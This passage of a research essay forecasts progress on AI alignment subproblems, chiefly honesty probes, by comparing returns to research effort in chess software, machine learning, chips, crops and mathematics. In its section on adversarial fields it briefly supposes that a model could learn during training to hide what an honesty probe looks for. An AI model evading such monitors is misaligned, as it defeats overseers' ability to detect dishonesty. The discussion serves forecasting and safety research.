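Performance therefore grows r times as fast as input, so doubling performance takes 2^(1/r) times the input. That is about 8.7 times when r is 0.32, a published estimate for US productivity, and about 1.6 times when r is 1.4, roughly the estimate for computer vision.

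The difference becomes large over several doublings. In the earlier example of a probe that has to cut its misses from 8 to 1 percent, A is one divided by the miss rate and has to double three times. With research input growing at 0.19 a year, the three doublings take 34 years if r is 0.32, 11 years if it is 1 and 8 years if it is 1.4.

The formula gives a single path for performance for any given r, so a probability has to come from uncertainty about r. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.32 and 1.4 on a logarithmic scale, the probe has a 44 percent chance of meeting the standard within 15 years. This understates the uncertainty, because progress also varies from year to year. Erdil and colleagues add random variation to the formula, including occasional sudden jumps.

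Estimating r for a new subproblem is difficult. The law has three unknown constants, so fitting it requires at least four measurements of performance, and more if they are noisy. Separating λ from β is harder still. US research and productivity rose so closely together between 1948 and 2014 that the 67 years of data contain only about three data points' worth of information for distinguishing λ and β. Their ratio r is easier to estimate than either constant, but a forecaster will usually have to borrow it from another field.

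A borrowed value of r also has to fit the measure of performance. AUROC is a bad choice for A because it can't exceed 1, so a probe that scores 0.8 can never double its score. One divided by the miss rate can keep doubling, but so can its square, which would give an r twice as large for the same research. An r from computer vision applies to probes only if "twice as good" means something similar in both fields, and this is often unclear.

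Spillovers cause a similar problem with the input. The economists who made the US estimate wanted to study the falling price of light, but gave up because they didn't know how to count all the research behind it, which included work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Progress on probes likewise depends on interpretability research in general and on changes in the AI models.

The Jones law works best when researchers are improving an existing method on a fixed test. It can fail badly if the test leaves out the difficult part. For example, the probe by Hollinsworth and colleagues worked well under one set of instructions and hardly at all under another. A curve fitted to results from the first set might correctly forecast further progress under those instructions but be useless for predicting when the probe will work in general.

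### A bad approach or a hard problem

When a method keeps failing, researchers may be using the wrong method, or the right one on a problem that takes a long time. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a solver who can't tell which. The solver can spend resources to think of a new approach at any time. Each approach is either flawed, in which case work on it never succeeds, or valid, in which case work on it succeeds at a random time, sooner on average if the problem is easy.

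Suppose an approach has a 50 percent chance of being valid and the problem has a 50 percent chance of being hard. A valid approach takes half a year of work on average if the problem is easy and four years if it is hard. After a year of failure with a first approach, the chance that it is valid falls to 31 percent, and the chance that the problem is hard rises to 61 percent. The solver then spends a year on a second approach, which also fails. The problem now has a 71 percent chance of being hard. This makes the first failure weaker evidence against the first approach, so the chance that it is valid rises to 35 percent.

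If the solver knew how hard the problem was, the best strategy would be to work on each approach for a fixed time and then abandon it for good. Wu proves that when the difficulty is unknown, it is better to alternate between new and old approaches. In one of his examples, the solver spends 1.06 units of time on the first approach and as long on the second, then splits the next 0.13 units between them before trying a third. The solver returns to the old approaches because the prospects of a new one have fallen further. The old ones haven't become more promising overall, since success with them would probably be slow.

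An abandoned line of research could become active again after its rivals fail, and the earlier person-years would then count toward the solution. Forecasters should therefore be careful about treating that labor as wasted.

Wu also derives a formula for the chance of success when there are many approaches, each with a small chance of being valid. With h for the chance that the problem is hard, it is

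1 − (1 − h) × e^(−vx(1 − e^(−aT/x))) − h × e^(−vx(1 − e^(−bT/x)))

Here T is total effort, x is the number of approaches, and v is the average number of valid approaches per approach tried. A valid approach succeeds at rate a if the problem is easy and b if it is hard. T/x is the effort spent on each approach.

Suppose one approach in ten is valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A valid approach takes 5 person-years on average if the problem is easy and 50 if it is hard. Spending 100 person-years on five approaches gives a 27 percent chance of success. Doubling the labor on the same five raises this only to 32 percent, while spreading the original 100 person-years over 20 approaches gives 45 percent. No amount of labor on the five can raise the chance above 39 percent, because there is a 61 percent chance that all of them are flawed.

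None of the other models has a ceiling like this. They assume that more effort eventually brings success, unless the forecaster separately allows for impossibility, so they will overestimate the chance of solving a subproblem that needs an idea nobody has had. Wu's model suits these subproblems better, although it still assumes that a solver can always start another approach with enough effort. Its basic form also treats every new approach as equally promising. If researchers try their best ideas first, later approaches will be less promising, and spreading effort across several approaches will help less than the model predicts.

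Funding can make it harder to get past the ceiling. In one version of the model, an investor pays an entrepreneur a share of the reward, and the entrepreneur bears the cost of coming up with new approaches. The entrepreneur then tries too few approaches and spends too long on each. A research group on a grant could easily be in the same position, since starting again with an unfamiliar method takes time and may mean fewer publications, while most of the benefit of a solution goes to other people.

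To use the model, a forecaster would need to count approaches as well as person-years, and the number of papers is a poor substitute for the number of approaches. If fifty groups trained probes on fifty datasets but all labeled honest and dishonest transcripts in the same way, their work would count as a single approach, because one mistake about what the labels mean could make all the probes fail.

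## Effort and progress in software and machine learning

A forecaster who uses the Jones law usually has to borrow r, the returns to research effort, from another field. Software and machine learning are the obvious choices, because the work resembles much of alignment research and several groups have estimated r for it. Most of these groups wanted to know what will happen when AI systems take over AI research. In that case, progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1, because each software improvement adds more research capacity than the next one needs, and slows down if r is below 1. The threshold of 1 has no special meaning while people do most of the research, but the estimates still show how much improvement each field got for its effort.

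### Eleven years of chess programming

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers test proposed changes on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers that plays each new version against the old one, and the results are public. Erdil and colleagues used the records from 2013 to 2024.

They measured progress by converting Stockfish's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, into computing time. A chess program plays better with more time to think, so improving its rating through better code is equivalent to speeding it up. Under their conversion, about 99 Elo points equal a doubling of efficiency. This gave them 255 measurements of progress. They measured effort by the number of tests Fishtest completed each day.

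They then fitted their version of the Jones law with random variation and jumps. This version suited Stockfish, which improved suddenly in 2020 when it began using a small neural network to evaluate positions. The best fit had λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, which makes r about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

Effort seems to have made a difference. A model in which the number of tests has no effect fits the data significantly worse (p = 0.004). Erdil and colleagues also fitted both models to the first 80 percent of the data and checked them against the rest. The model that included effort gave the remaining data about 16 times the probability that the other model did. This evidence is fairly modest for a field with such good records, though US productivity data fail the same kind of significance test.

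Dividing the growth rates, a common shortcut, implies an r of 2.4 rather than 0.83, because Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent. With an r of 2.4, a third more effort would eventually double the program's efficiency, whereas with 0.83 doubling it takes 2.3 times the effort.

The shortcut of dividing growth rates goes wrong because it assumes a field has settled into steady growth. A young project can improve quickly with constant effort because it still has easy improvements to find, and dividing the growth rates would then give an infinite r. If the fitted value of r is right, 23 percent annual growth in testing can sustain only about 19 percent annual progress in the long run, so most of Stockfish's 55 percent was temporary. Many alignment subproblems are also young, so a forecaster who divides growth rates will probably be too optimistic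 about them.

Stockfish is also an imperfect guide to person-years, because the number of tests depends both on how many ideas the developers have and on how many computers volunteers lend. If computing power per developer rose over those years, labor grew more slowly than testing, and the r for labor alone would probably be higher.

### Four fields with one measurement each

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), SAT solvers (programs that look for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions) and linear programming (finding the best plan when the goal and the limits are all linear formulas). For each field, they had a single figure for progress, an average rate over a period of four to 21 years. They measured effort by counting the people who wrote papers that a database had tagged with the topic.

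| Field | Progress in efficiency | Central estimate of r | 90% interval | r from dividing growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 55% a year, 2013–2024 | 0.83 | about 0.58–1.07 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | doubled every 9 months, 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | doubled every 11 months, 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | doubled every 2 years, 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
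| Linear programming | doubled every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

One measurement is too few to fit the Jones law, so Erdil and colleagues started with a very wide prior, which gave r a 90 percent chance of being between 0.03 and 37.5, and updated it on the measurement. This narrowed the range greatly, but the result depends partly on the starting assumptions. One of these was that effort and efficiency typically both grow at steady rates, which the shortcut also assumes.

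All four central estimates lie between 1, the middle of the starting range, and the result of dividing growth rates, and three are much closer to the latter. If dividing growth rates is as misleading in these fields as in chess, one measurement per field is not enough to reveal it.

The estimate for SAT solvers is especially weak. Its doubling time comes from a paper whose abstract says that better algorithms had at least as much impact as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this claim with the traditional figure for hardware, a doubling every two years. The estimate is too weak to show that research on SAT solvers is four times as productive as research on chess programs.

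"Efficiency" also means different things in different rows of the table. In computer vision, it refers to the computing power needed to train a model to a given accuracy; in reinforcement learning, to how much experience the learner needs; and in chess, to running time. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same research, gives the most weight to chess because its data are the best. A forecaster of alignment progress should probably also give chess the most weight, even though the other fields look more like AI research.

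### Computing power as a second input

Language models are a closer comparison for work on probes, since the two fields share many institutions and tools. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists two estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who measured effort by the number of published papers. They put r at 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, and at 1.26 for computer vision. But counting papers misses much of the work inside AI companies.

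Another approach uses the inputs of a single company, OpenAI, after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The growth rates here are continuous, so 1.1 means that something triples each year. The efficiency of language-model software grew at about 1.1, OpenAI's spending on computing at 1.3 and its staff at 0.85. If computing makes up about two-thirds of the cost of research, then

r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

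Each input's weight is its share of spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is reasonable. A company that minimizes its costs will keep buying an input until another dollar spent on it achieves no more than a dollar spent elsewhere. The input's share of the budget then equals the percentage by which research effort would rise if that input rose by 1 percent. The weights will be wrong if the company misjudges what its researchers and computers contribute.

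A forecaster who counted only people would divide 1.1 by 0.85 and get a return of 1.29. That figure is useful only if computing power keeps growing alongside staff as it did in those years. If computing power stops growing, doubling the staff raises total research effort by about 26 percent (a factor of 2^0.33). The return to labor alone is then a third of 0.96, or about 0.32, and doubling the software's efficiency would take about nine times as many people. A forecaster who relied on 1.29 would expect it to take 1.7 times as many.

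Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, also found that labor can make up for only a small part of a shortage of computing power. An AI model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In their main forecasting model, which omits labor, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of the time horizon. With labor added as an input, the growth of the time horizon still falls by about 45 percent. That figure includes the effect of having less computing power to train the AI models themselves, so it overstates how much the research depends on computing power.

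For honesty probes, the weight on computing should be well below two-thirds, because training a linear probe takes very little computing. Training models to lie so that researchers can test the probes may take much more. A count of people also leaves out access to the largest models, which outside researchers often can't buy.

### Replacing computing power with people

The calculation for OpenAI assumes that extra people can always make up for missing computing power, though at a worsening rate. There may instead be a limit to what people can do without experiments. Economists often model this with the formula

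effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where K is computing power and L is labor, both measured relative to today, and the halves give them equal weight. The constant ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the kind of weighted average used for OpenAI. If ρ is negative, effort has a ceiling no matter how much labor there is.

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers ρ = −0.2. At that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast as today. In the formula above, L^ρ approaches zero as labor grows, which limits the speedup to 2^5, or 32.

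Ordinary research data would hardly show whether such a ceiling exists, because doubling labor raises effort by 40 percent if ρ is −0.2 and by 41 percent if ρ is 0. Ten times the labor multiplies effort by 2.8 in the first case and 3.2 in the second. The difference is therefore unimportant for a subproblem whose labor will grow by a few times over the next decade. It would matter more if AI agents multiplied labor a hundredfold, which would multiply effort by 6 in the first case and 10 in the second.

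In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers and computing power substitute for each other, based on the choices of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If companies reacted by buying far more computing per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. The companies did, and the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58. An elasticity above 1 means that labor can fully replace computing power in the long run.

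But the models also grew, so each experiment on a model near the largest size required more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu used the number of such experiments a company could run instead of its raw computing power, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

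Both estimates rely on a lot of guesswork about wages and computing budgets, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest randomly giving research teams different amounts of labor and computing power or, much more cheaply, surveying managers about how much faster their teams would progress with twice as much of each. Alignment teams could answer the same survey in an afternoon.

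### Whose work counts, and whether it caused the progress

How broadly a field is defined also affects r. Modern language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and were developed largely in computer vision. An estimate of r for language models that counts only language researchers leaves out the vision researchers who developed them.

If a count of researchers missed the same share of them every year, r would not change, but company staff have probably grown faster than the wider research community. Dividing the rate of progress by staff growth of 0.85 gives an r of 1.29. If the relevant workforce included academics and grew at only 0.4, r would be 2.75 for the same progress.

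Neither boundary is obviously right, but a forecaster should at least use the same one throughout. Applying a high r from a broad count to a small, fast-growing group of probe researchers would make progress look much too easy, and the opposite mistake would make it look too hard.

A harder problem is that effort may follow progress. Stockfish's developers may have run more tests after 2020 because neural networks had given them many new things to try. Effort and progress would then rise together even if the extra tests achieved little, and an estimate would overstate their effect. In AI safety, the bias could easily go the other way. If funders put more money into a problem because it is stuck, effort will rise while progress is poor, and the effort will look less useful than it was. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate for Stockfish could be too high or too low.

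The usual way to isolate the effect of effort on progress is to find an event that changed the amount of effort but could not have affected progress in any other way. A search for such an event in computer chess found none. For AI safety, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 may be one, because it suddenly removed a major funder for reasons that had nothing to do with research. Comparing research agendas that depended on FTX money with those that did not would be worth trying, although a single event would give only weak evidence.

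Computing power creates a similar confusion, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out. The estimates of r for AI come from a period when computing power was growing very fast, and some ideas only help substantially at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is far better than older designs with a lot of computing power but only slightly better with a little. Progress that looks like the result of research may therefore also have needed more computing power.

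### How high r could be

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the most optimistic of the detailed estimates of r, with a best guess of 1 to 4. It starts with the value of 1.4 for computer vision and adjusts it upward twice. Training methods combine with later improvements, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, which could raise r by up to a factor of 2. Counting new abilities as well as efficiency could plausibly double it again.

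Both adjustments are judgments, though it is reasonable to think that measuring efficiency alone misses a lot of progress. ChatGPT, for example, was far more useful than the model it came from, but no measure of training cost reflects this improvement.

Forethought also compares progress in software in general with growth in the number of people working on it. The median class of algorithms, applied to large datasets, improved by 28 percent a year, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent, which suggests an r of about 4. The argument is weak because most programmers do not invent algorithms and because it uses the same shortcut that failed for chess.

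The study that produced the 28 percent figure also found that nearly half the classes of algorithms barely improved over several decades. Researchers estimate r for fields where somebody has measured steady improvement, so the collection of r values tends to leave out fields where years of work produced no progress. A forecaster who applies an r from this collection to a subproblem is therefore assuming that work on it will succeed.

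Forethought lowers its range to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where computing power stops growing. Researchers would then have fewer experiments to learn from and would lose the easy discoveries that come with each new scale. Forethought does not lower the range further, since researchers might find ways around the shortage. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

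Two estimates of r from 2026 are close to 1. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs are both tripling each year, so r is ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1. They acknowledge that this is rough and mention another estimate that efficiency is improving tenfold a year, which would raise r to 2.1. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would lower r.

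Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 0.92 by staff growth of 0.86 to get 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The efficiency figure combines four estimates that range from 0.09 to 1.17. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) produced the highest in *The Price of Progress*, using the falling prices of open models and subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. The lowest comes from an experiment that retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. By its estimate, changes whose benefit depends on scale account for a factor of 2,700 in the 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, which leaves an improvement of only about 2.6-fold in 11 years.

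Dividing these by the same growth in staff gives r values of 1.36 and 0.10. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether AI progress will become self-accelerating, while knowing the growth of research labor would remove 11 percent. The balance may be different for most alignment subproblems, where headcounts are less well known than at labs, but the simulations suggest that a forecaster could spend too much time counting people and too little measuring what they achieved.

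The estimates near 1 are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The calculation for OpenAI, Cunningham and colleagues' value and part of Tadepalli's all rely on similar figures for training efficiency, so an error in those figures would affect all three.

METR (2026) has tried to measure the returns to effort more directly, using a public contest to train a small language model called NanoGPT to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Each further 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor, or about four working days at a full cost of $150,000 per person-year. Doubling the speed would take about 70 such improvements, or 1.2 person-years, if the cost of each one stayed the same, but that cost would almost certainly rise. Even so, few alignment problems could be improved this cheaply, because the contest has a score that anyone can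 check within minutes and that means the same thing for every entry.

### A field with an opponent

Honesty monitors might get worse because a model could learn during training to hide what a probe looks for. Chess strength and classifier accuracy on ordinary images do not have this problem, so the robustness of image classifiers to attack is a better comparison. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel an image with a change that people hardly notice, and researchers have spent more than a decade trying to prevent this.

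Researchers have written thousands of papers on the subject. Robustness, red-teaming and safeguards made up about a third of the conference papers on AI safety, though only some of those concern image classifiers.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defenses against a standard set of attacks. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. The test measures robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a classifier still gets right when an attacker can alter every pixel by a small amount. A well-known defense from 2017 scores 44 percent. The best score reached about 66 percent in 2020, 71 percent in 2023 and 75 percent in 2024. Good classifiers get almost all unaltered pictures right.

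The error rate therefore fell from 56 to 25 percent in seven years, slightly more than one halving. If performance is one divided by the error rate, and the total amount of work grew tenfold during that time, which seems conservative, then r is about 0.35. Even this may overstate the contribution of the field's own work, because much of the improvement came from larger models and from training on millions of artificial images, which progress in image generation made available.

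Some of the apparent progress was also false. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defenses that a leading conference had just accepted. They completely defeated six and partly defeated a seventh. A forecaster who had plotted the accuracy reported in each paper would have seen rapid improvement that had not happened. RobustBench has a more trustworthy record because it tests every defense in the same way, but it began only in 2020, after years of research on defenses.

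Perfect performance on this test may also be impossible. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues estimated in 2024 that robust accuracy would level off at around 90 percent even with enormous computing power. People seem to do no better, because some of the altered pictures no longer match their labels. Researchers would therefore never meet a standard of 99 percent, however many person-years they put in.

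In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr describe progress as slow even on toy problems like this one. They think language models are harder still, because it is less clear what counts as a successful attack and harder to test a defense properly. They warn that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress.

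When honesty probes are tested on a fixed set of labeled transcripts from a fixed model, research on them resembles work on a chess program, and an r of about 0.83 is a reasonable starting point. In the earlier example, where a probe has to cut its misses from 8 to 1 percent and effort grows at 0.19 a year, this gives a wait of about 13 years. If the probe has to work on models that have learned to evade it, 0.35 is a better guess, and the wait is about 31 years. Both figures assume that the test stays valid. Researchers cannot yet rely on a probe's score meaning the same thing from year to year, as Stockfish's developers could with wins between 2013 and 2024.

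## Effort and progress in other sciences, mathematics and engineering

Records of research on computer chips, crops and disease go back forty years or more, much further than those for chess programs. In the best-known study of these records, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that maintaining the same percentage rate of improvement took more and more researchers in almost every area they examined.

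Their measure is

research productivity = yearly growth rate of the output ÷ effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the average pay of highly educated workers, rather than a headcount. It therefore includes equipment costs and gives less weight to people who earn less.

The 2017 draft by Bloom, Jones and colleagues describes how they measured research output and input in each field. For chips, the output is the number of transistors that fit on a processor, which doubled about every two years. The input is the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. Between 1971 and 2014, the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold while the rate of improvement stayed the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18.

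For crops, the output is the average yield on American farms, which roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Effort on breeding better corn rose 23-fold from 1969 to 2009. Research productivity fell by an even larger factor, 52, because yields were also growing more slowly by the end.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures medical research effort by counting publications, because spending on a single disease is hard to find. It measures output as the years of life saved by falling death rates. Between 1975 and 2006, research productivity for cancer fell by a factor of 1.2 if every publication counts as effort, but by 4.8 if only clinical trials count. For heart disease, between 1968 and 2011, the two figures are 5.3 and 25.3.

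Research productivity for cancer rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, from more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published trial in 1985 to just over one in 2006. Research in a young field can evidently get easier for a while, which is another reason not to extrapolate from the field's first few years.

### What the 18-fold rise means for a forecast

Chips have the best returns in the study, despite the 18-fold figure. Productivity fell quickly because research effort was growing quickly. Density doubled more than 20 times over those years, so each doubling took only about 15 percent more effort than the one before.

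The table converts the results into r, the returns to research effort, assuming that λ is 1 (twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast). The last column shows how much more research effort it takes to double the output.

| Field | Rise in research effort | r | Effort needed to double the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 18× | 5 | 1.15× |
| US productivity, 1930s–2000s | 23× | 0.32 | 9× |
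| Wheat, breeding and crop protection, 1969–2009 | 2× | 0.27 | 13× |
| Corn, breeding and crop protection, 1969–2009 | 5× | 0.22 | 23× |
| Corn, breeding only, 1969–2009 | 23× | 0.14 | 147× |

These values differ far more than the estimates for software do. In the earlier example, a lie-detection probe has to cut its misses from 8 to 1 percent while research effort grows at 0.19 a year. This takes about two years with the r for chips and 78 years with the r for corn breeding. Corn alone would be a poor comparison for a lie detector, but chips aren't obviously a better one.

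### Which research to count

Much of the criticism of Bloom and colleagues concerns their choice of input. Alexey Guzey and colleagues argued in 2021 that reasonable changes to it would alter the results, especially for chips. The headline figure for the rise in chip research was 25-fold in a draft that the economist Brad DeLong quoted in January 2017 and 78-fold in an article from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2017).

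In the final study, the estimated rise in research effort depends heavily on which research is counted. Counting only the share of each company's research that its patents suggest was about semiconductors gives an 8-fold rise and an r of about 7.3. Applying the same rule to Intel alone gives a 347-fold rise and an r of about 2.6.

The blog Nintil reanalyzed the same data after noticing that Intel dominates them. From 1996 to 2015, Intel's research spending rose 6.7-fold, while its rival AMD's rose only 2.4-fold. But AMD pays TSMC to make its chips. The number of effective researchers rose 8-fold between 1995 and 2015 if we count only TSMC and the equipment makers, which shrink transistors. With density doubling every two years, r is about 3.3. So research productivity fell on all of these measures, although r could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

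For cotton, whether research productivity fell or rose depends on which research is counted. It fell by a factor of 3.8 if only breeding research is counted, but rose if pesticide and herbicide research is included, because that research grew much more slowly.

The pay figures matter less. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, tried assuming that researchers' pay grew one percentage point a year faster than in their main series. This lowered the estimated growth in effort and raised r for the US economy to about 0.4.

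Dividing all spending by pay also hides the role of equipment. In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder To Find?*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2022) treated research equipment as a separate input for the US from 1968 to 2019. They found that equipment and researchers are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.7 to 0.8, and that the productivity of research labor rose by about 1 percent a year. If they are right, some of the apparent decline in research productivity comes from treating two inputs as one.

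### Research that takes decades and then wears out

Bloom and colleagues compare each period's progress with the research done in that period. Alston and Pardey (2022) argue in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* that this is badly wrong for farming, where standard models spread the effects of research over 35 or 50 years. A new crop variety takes years to breed and more years to reach most farms. It later becomes less useful because pests adapt or a better variety replaces it.

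Alston and Pardey agree that growth per unit of research has fallen, but they dispute the explanation. Their own series for the US economy shows a 38-fold fall between 1935 and 2005. If knowledge wears out, a constant research budget eventually only replaces the knowledge being lost, and productivity stops growing even though researchers are as capable as ever.

Wear changes the estimate of a stock of effort too. If a share δ of the useful stock disappears each year, and the yearly flow F has always grown at a continuous rate g, then

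useful stock = F ÷ (g + δ)

With a flow of 30 person-years and g at 0.19, the stock is about 160 person-years without depreciation. It is about 90 person-years if δ is 15 percent, the rate that most studies of industrial research assume. Probes probably depreciate at least this fast, since researchers have to train a new one for each new model, though the methods and datasets may last longer.

### Is steady percentage growth a sensible baseline?

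DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, thought it odd to treat exponential growth as normal. By his count, chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, a 32-million-fold increase. He was not surprised that going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density took 25 times as many researchers as the first doubling.

Clancy's review of the debate, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives a simpler case. Between 1980 and 2008, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year. As yields rose, the same gain became a smaller percentage, so the growth rate fell from 1.5 to 1 percent. Clancy thinks people mostly agree on what the data show and disagree about whether to call it "harder". Bloom and colleagues say a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

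The name doesn't affect r, which only relates the amount of effort to the amount of improvement. The baseline matters a lot when a forecaster has too little data to estimate r and extends a trend instead. Suppose a team of constant size cuts a probe's misses from 8 to 7 percent in a year. That result fits a trend of removing one percentage point a year, which would reach 1 percent in six more years. It also fits a trend of removing an eighth of the remaining misses each year, which would take more than 14.

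Guzey and colleagues also objected that most progress comes from inventing new kinds of technology. For example, horses may have become harder to breed for speed, but people invented cars. Bloom and colleagues had a partial answer in data on public companies, which can switch to a new technology whenever that is profitable. For the 469 companies they could follow over three decades, sales growth per effective researcher fell by about 11 percent a year, although sales depend on a lot besides research.

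### Did the extra researchers make any difference?

Erdil and colleagues asked whether the US data show that research effort had any effect on productivity. They fitted a version of the Jones law that includes random variation to yearly figures from 1948 to 2014. The best fit had an r of about 0.25, close to the published 0.32. But they could not reject the hypothesis that λ is 0 (p = 0.13), which would mean that the number of researchers has no influence on progress.

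They also refitted the model to 100 artificial datasets simulated from it. In six of them, λ came out negative, which would mean that adding researchers slows progress. Without those six, r has a standard error of only 0.056, so the estimate looks precise if one already assumes that research contributes to progress.

This means that the 66 years of data support a forecast based on effort hardly better than they support one that extends the trend in productivity, though it doesn't show that research is useless. For a subproblem with four or five years of noisy test scores, the data will usually give even weaker support for a forecast based on effort.

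### More patents, less growth

The most important recent work separates turning research into ideas from turning ideas into growth, two steps that Bloom and colleagues combine. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, linked patents to records of all US firms over 45 years. They found that patents per unit of research are increasing, and that firms whose patenting grows faster still see faster growth in output per worker. However, firms now achieve less growth for a given growth in patents.

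Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay about a 2025 version of the study, reports that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen by 50 percent since 1977 and that "breakthrough" patents per dollar have tripled. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The essay attributes the slowdown to markets, where less productive firms have been gaining market share from better ones.

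Patents are a doubtful measure of ideas. Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Adjustment in Industry Deflators Strengthens Estimated Innovation–Productivity Relationships*, point out that patents vary widely in novelty and value, and that firms sometimes file them only to protect existing products. The paper's title also suggests that poor price data may have hidden some of innovation's effect on productivity.

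In alignment, the equivalent of a patent count would be a count of papers or new probes. Either count could keep rising in proportion to the number of researchers without bringing honesty monitoring closer to being reliable enough for a developer to depend on.

### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematics avoids some of these measurement problems because a conjecture is open until somebody proves or disproves it, usually on a known date. AI Impacts, a research group, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when people proposed and resolved them. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020), it found that the waiting times roughly follow an exponential curve with a half-life of about 100 years. The method also uses conjectures that are still open, so one proposed 60 years ago counts as having a waiting time of at least 60 years.

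An exponential curve means that a conjecture has the same chance of being resolved each year, about 0.7 percent, whether it is 10 years old or 150. Since there are far more mathematicians than there used to be, this could mean that effort doesn't matter, but Cotton-Barratt's Pareto model also predicts it if the stock of effort on each conjecture grows steadily. If that growth has been 3 percent a year, which is only a guess, α is about 0.23. A subproblem with the same α and effort growing at 0.19 a year would then have a 50 percent chance of being solved within 16 years. If only calendar time matters, reaching that chance would take 100 years. Data on the conjectures alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

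The list is also biased toward conjectures that stayed open for a long time, because one proved within months is usually remembered as a theorem. A list fixed in advance avoids part of this problem. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for seven problems, and by the end of 2024 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. That is one success in about 150 problem-years, which also implies a half-life of around 100 years. But a single success is very little evidence, and the institute chose problems that mathematicians had already tried many times to solve.

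### The proofs of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, AI systems resolved famous problems much faster than this. On October 18, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof, along with a computer-checked version, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result also implies two other central conjectures, so even the number of problems solved is hard to count.

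On November 24, OpenAI released solutions to what *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts, 2026) calls the two big open problems in optimization. One was to find a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, an efficient method whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. Earlier that month, a startup's system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run.

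At the old rate, mathematicians would resolve one conjecture from a list of 100 famous open ones about every 17 months, but these results came within six weeks. The number of mathematicians had barely changed, so no rate based on person-years could have predicted them. The rate at which linear-programming software improved between 1998 and 2018 would not have helped either, since it measures how fast programs run, not how close anyone is to a proof.

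It is also unclear how to count this work toward cumulative research effort. Measuring AI labor by the human time it saves requires estimating how long people would have taken. For a problem that experts had failed to solve in 35 years, the best available estimate may be "perhaps another century", and that estimate comes from the curve whose predictions have just failed.

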